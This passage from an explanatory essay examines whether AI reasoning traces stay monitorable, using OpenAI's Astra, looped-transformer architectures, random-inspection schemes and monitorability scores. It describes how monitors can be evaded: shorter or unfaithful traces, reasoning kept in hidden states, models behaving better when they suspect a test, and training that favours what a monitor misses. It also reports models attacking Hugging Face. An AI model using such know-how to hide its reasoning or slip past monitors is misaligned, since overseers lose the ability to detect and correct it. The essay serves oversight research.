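As of July 2026, no AI company had described in detail how it encrypted reasoning traces, according to Panfilov and colleagues. Outsiders still learned enough from experiments to find the flaw. If the design had been published, a well-meaning reader might have found the flaw earlier.

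A monitor built on Kerckhoffs's principle would still work if everyone knew that it existed, what it read and which behavior it looked for. Only its "key" would be secret, and this would be something small and replaceable, such as the random choice of which sessions to inspect closely. Suppose a company announces that it inspects 5% of sessions, chosen at random, and someone needs 100 sessions to do serious harm. The chance that all 100 escape inspection is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Knowing the 5% figure doesn't help that person avoid inspection, because they can't tell which sessions will be chosen.

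Unpublished tests can serve the same purpose. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned to pass them. Publishing a test in detail makes it unreliable for later models, because they may be trained on the description. The company then has to write a new one.

OpenAI has already made much of its monitoring design public. It has announced that it monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, that the monitor reads both traces and actions, and that the most urgent alerts page its security team. Future models will probably have access to this information too, so a monitoring scheme can't depend on being secret from them.

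A model's knowledge that it is being monitored is a problem if it changes what the model writes. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes wrote a disproportionately short trace simply because it knew a monitor was present. Models also notice tests more often than they used to. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks in a simulation, Astra's traces showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

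The comparison with ciphers is limited because cryptographers have mathematical reasons to think a good cipher is hard to break without the key, while nobody has comparable reasons to trust a language model that monitors another model's reasoning. If the monitor consistently misses a certain kind of wording, choosing sessions to inspect at random won't help, because the monitor will miss it in whichever sessions it inspects.

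Training can also teach a model to exploit a monitor's weaknesses, even if nobody discloses them. If the monitor's verdicts affect the reward, training will favor whatever the monitor fails to detect. A company that publishes its monitor's design but keeps the verdicts out of training may therefore be safer than one that keeps the design secret but trains on the verdicts.

### Reasoning that the model never writes down

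A monitor can read only what a model writes, but a network also does a lot of computation between tokens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the readable trace a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). In a later talk, Korbak said that models had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because their architecture limited what they could do without it. He said they were also bad at keeping information out of their traces, even when told to.

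Days before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported a change that could weaken the first of these limits. Part of Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary network passes each token through its layers once, while a looped network sends the hidden states back through some of the same layers before it produces the next token, without generating any text in between.

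The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 blocks of layers. It runs every token through all 22 blocks twice, so it has the depth of a 44-block network but stores only 22 sets of weights.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra has loops, though Raschka thinks it very likely. He quotes Pachocki's statement that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limit is reassuring because a model with twice the depth would still depend on its trace for long chains of reasoning. For example, a network with 100 layers can carry out 100 steps in sequence before it produces a token, and looping through all the layers twice would allow 200. Writing a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 steps, since each written token becomes input to the first layer.

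Most objections were about where the technique might lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that several experts feared other companies would copy it and go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' traces had been one of the only ways to find out what happened.

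### Is Astra harder to monitor?

In OpenAI's tests, a model called Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. For instance, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues designed these tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* because they expected readable reasoning to be fragile under new training methods and larger scale. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

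When the monitor could read only the traces, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap mostly closed in several tests but not in others. In one set of health questions, material the researchers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that material.

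A monitor that saw only actions and replies did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, in part because Astra's replies more often acknowledged a hint. But a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

Astra can also do more with no written reasoning at all. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how long a task the model could handle this way, measured by the time a person would need, and OpenAI says the results suggest roughly a tenfold increase. Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. When its traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. So the second of Korbak's two reasons for trusting traces is also weaker than it was in 2025. But OpenAI still found no sign that Astra can conceal its reasoning on tasks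 it can do only by writing that reasoning out.

These changes don't show that recurrent depth is the cause. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but that statement doesn't address why the traces are shorter. Pachocki gives other causes, including better early training, which makes models smarter even when they write nothing. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for such control didn't exist yet.

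A less readable model also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relied on the models' traces, so if it catches less when reading Astra's, some of the apparent improvement isn't real. But to account for the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also did better in tests that depended only on its actions, so it probably does behave better than its predecessor, though the exact margin is unknown.

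### Hidden from whom?

Whether outsiders can see a computation and whether overseers can understand it are separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

| | Overseers can read it as text | Overseers can't read it as text |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't see it** | Reasoning trace of a closed model | Hidden states of a closed model |
| **Outsiders can see it** | Reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1 | Hidden states of Nanbeige4.2-3B |

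When a provider encrypts a reasoning trace, customers can't read it but the provider still can. If the model does the same reasoning in its hidden states, neither can read it. For example, anyone can download Nanbeige4.2-3B and print every number it computes in its loops, but the numbers don't form sentences.

Kahn notes that a model that writes down less of its reasoning is also harder to distill. This gives a company that wants to prevent copying a reason to reduce written reasoning, even though doing so would take away text that its safety monitor reads. How a provider acts when these goals conflict could show which matters more to it.

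OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace. One is activation monitoring, in which a program is trained to recognize signs of misbehavior in the model's hidden states. Pachocki wants to combine it with reading traces. Activation monitoring could in principle detect things that a model never writes down, but a person can't check its results by reading, as they can with a trace. An outside evaluator would also need access to the hidden states, which companies guard even more closely than the traces.
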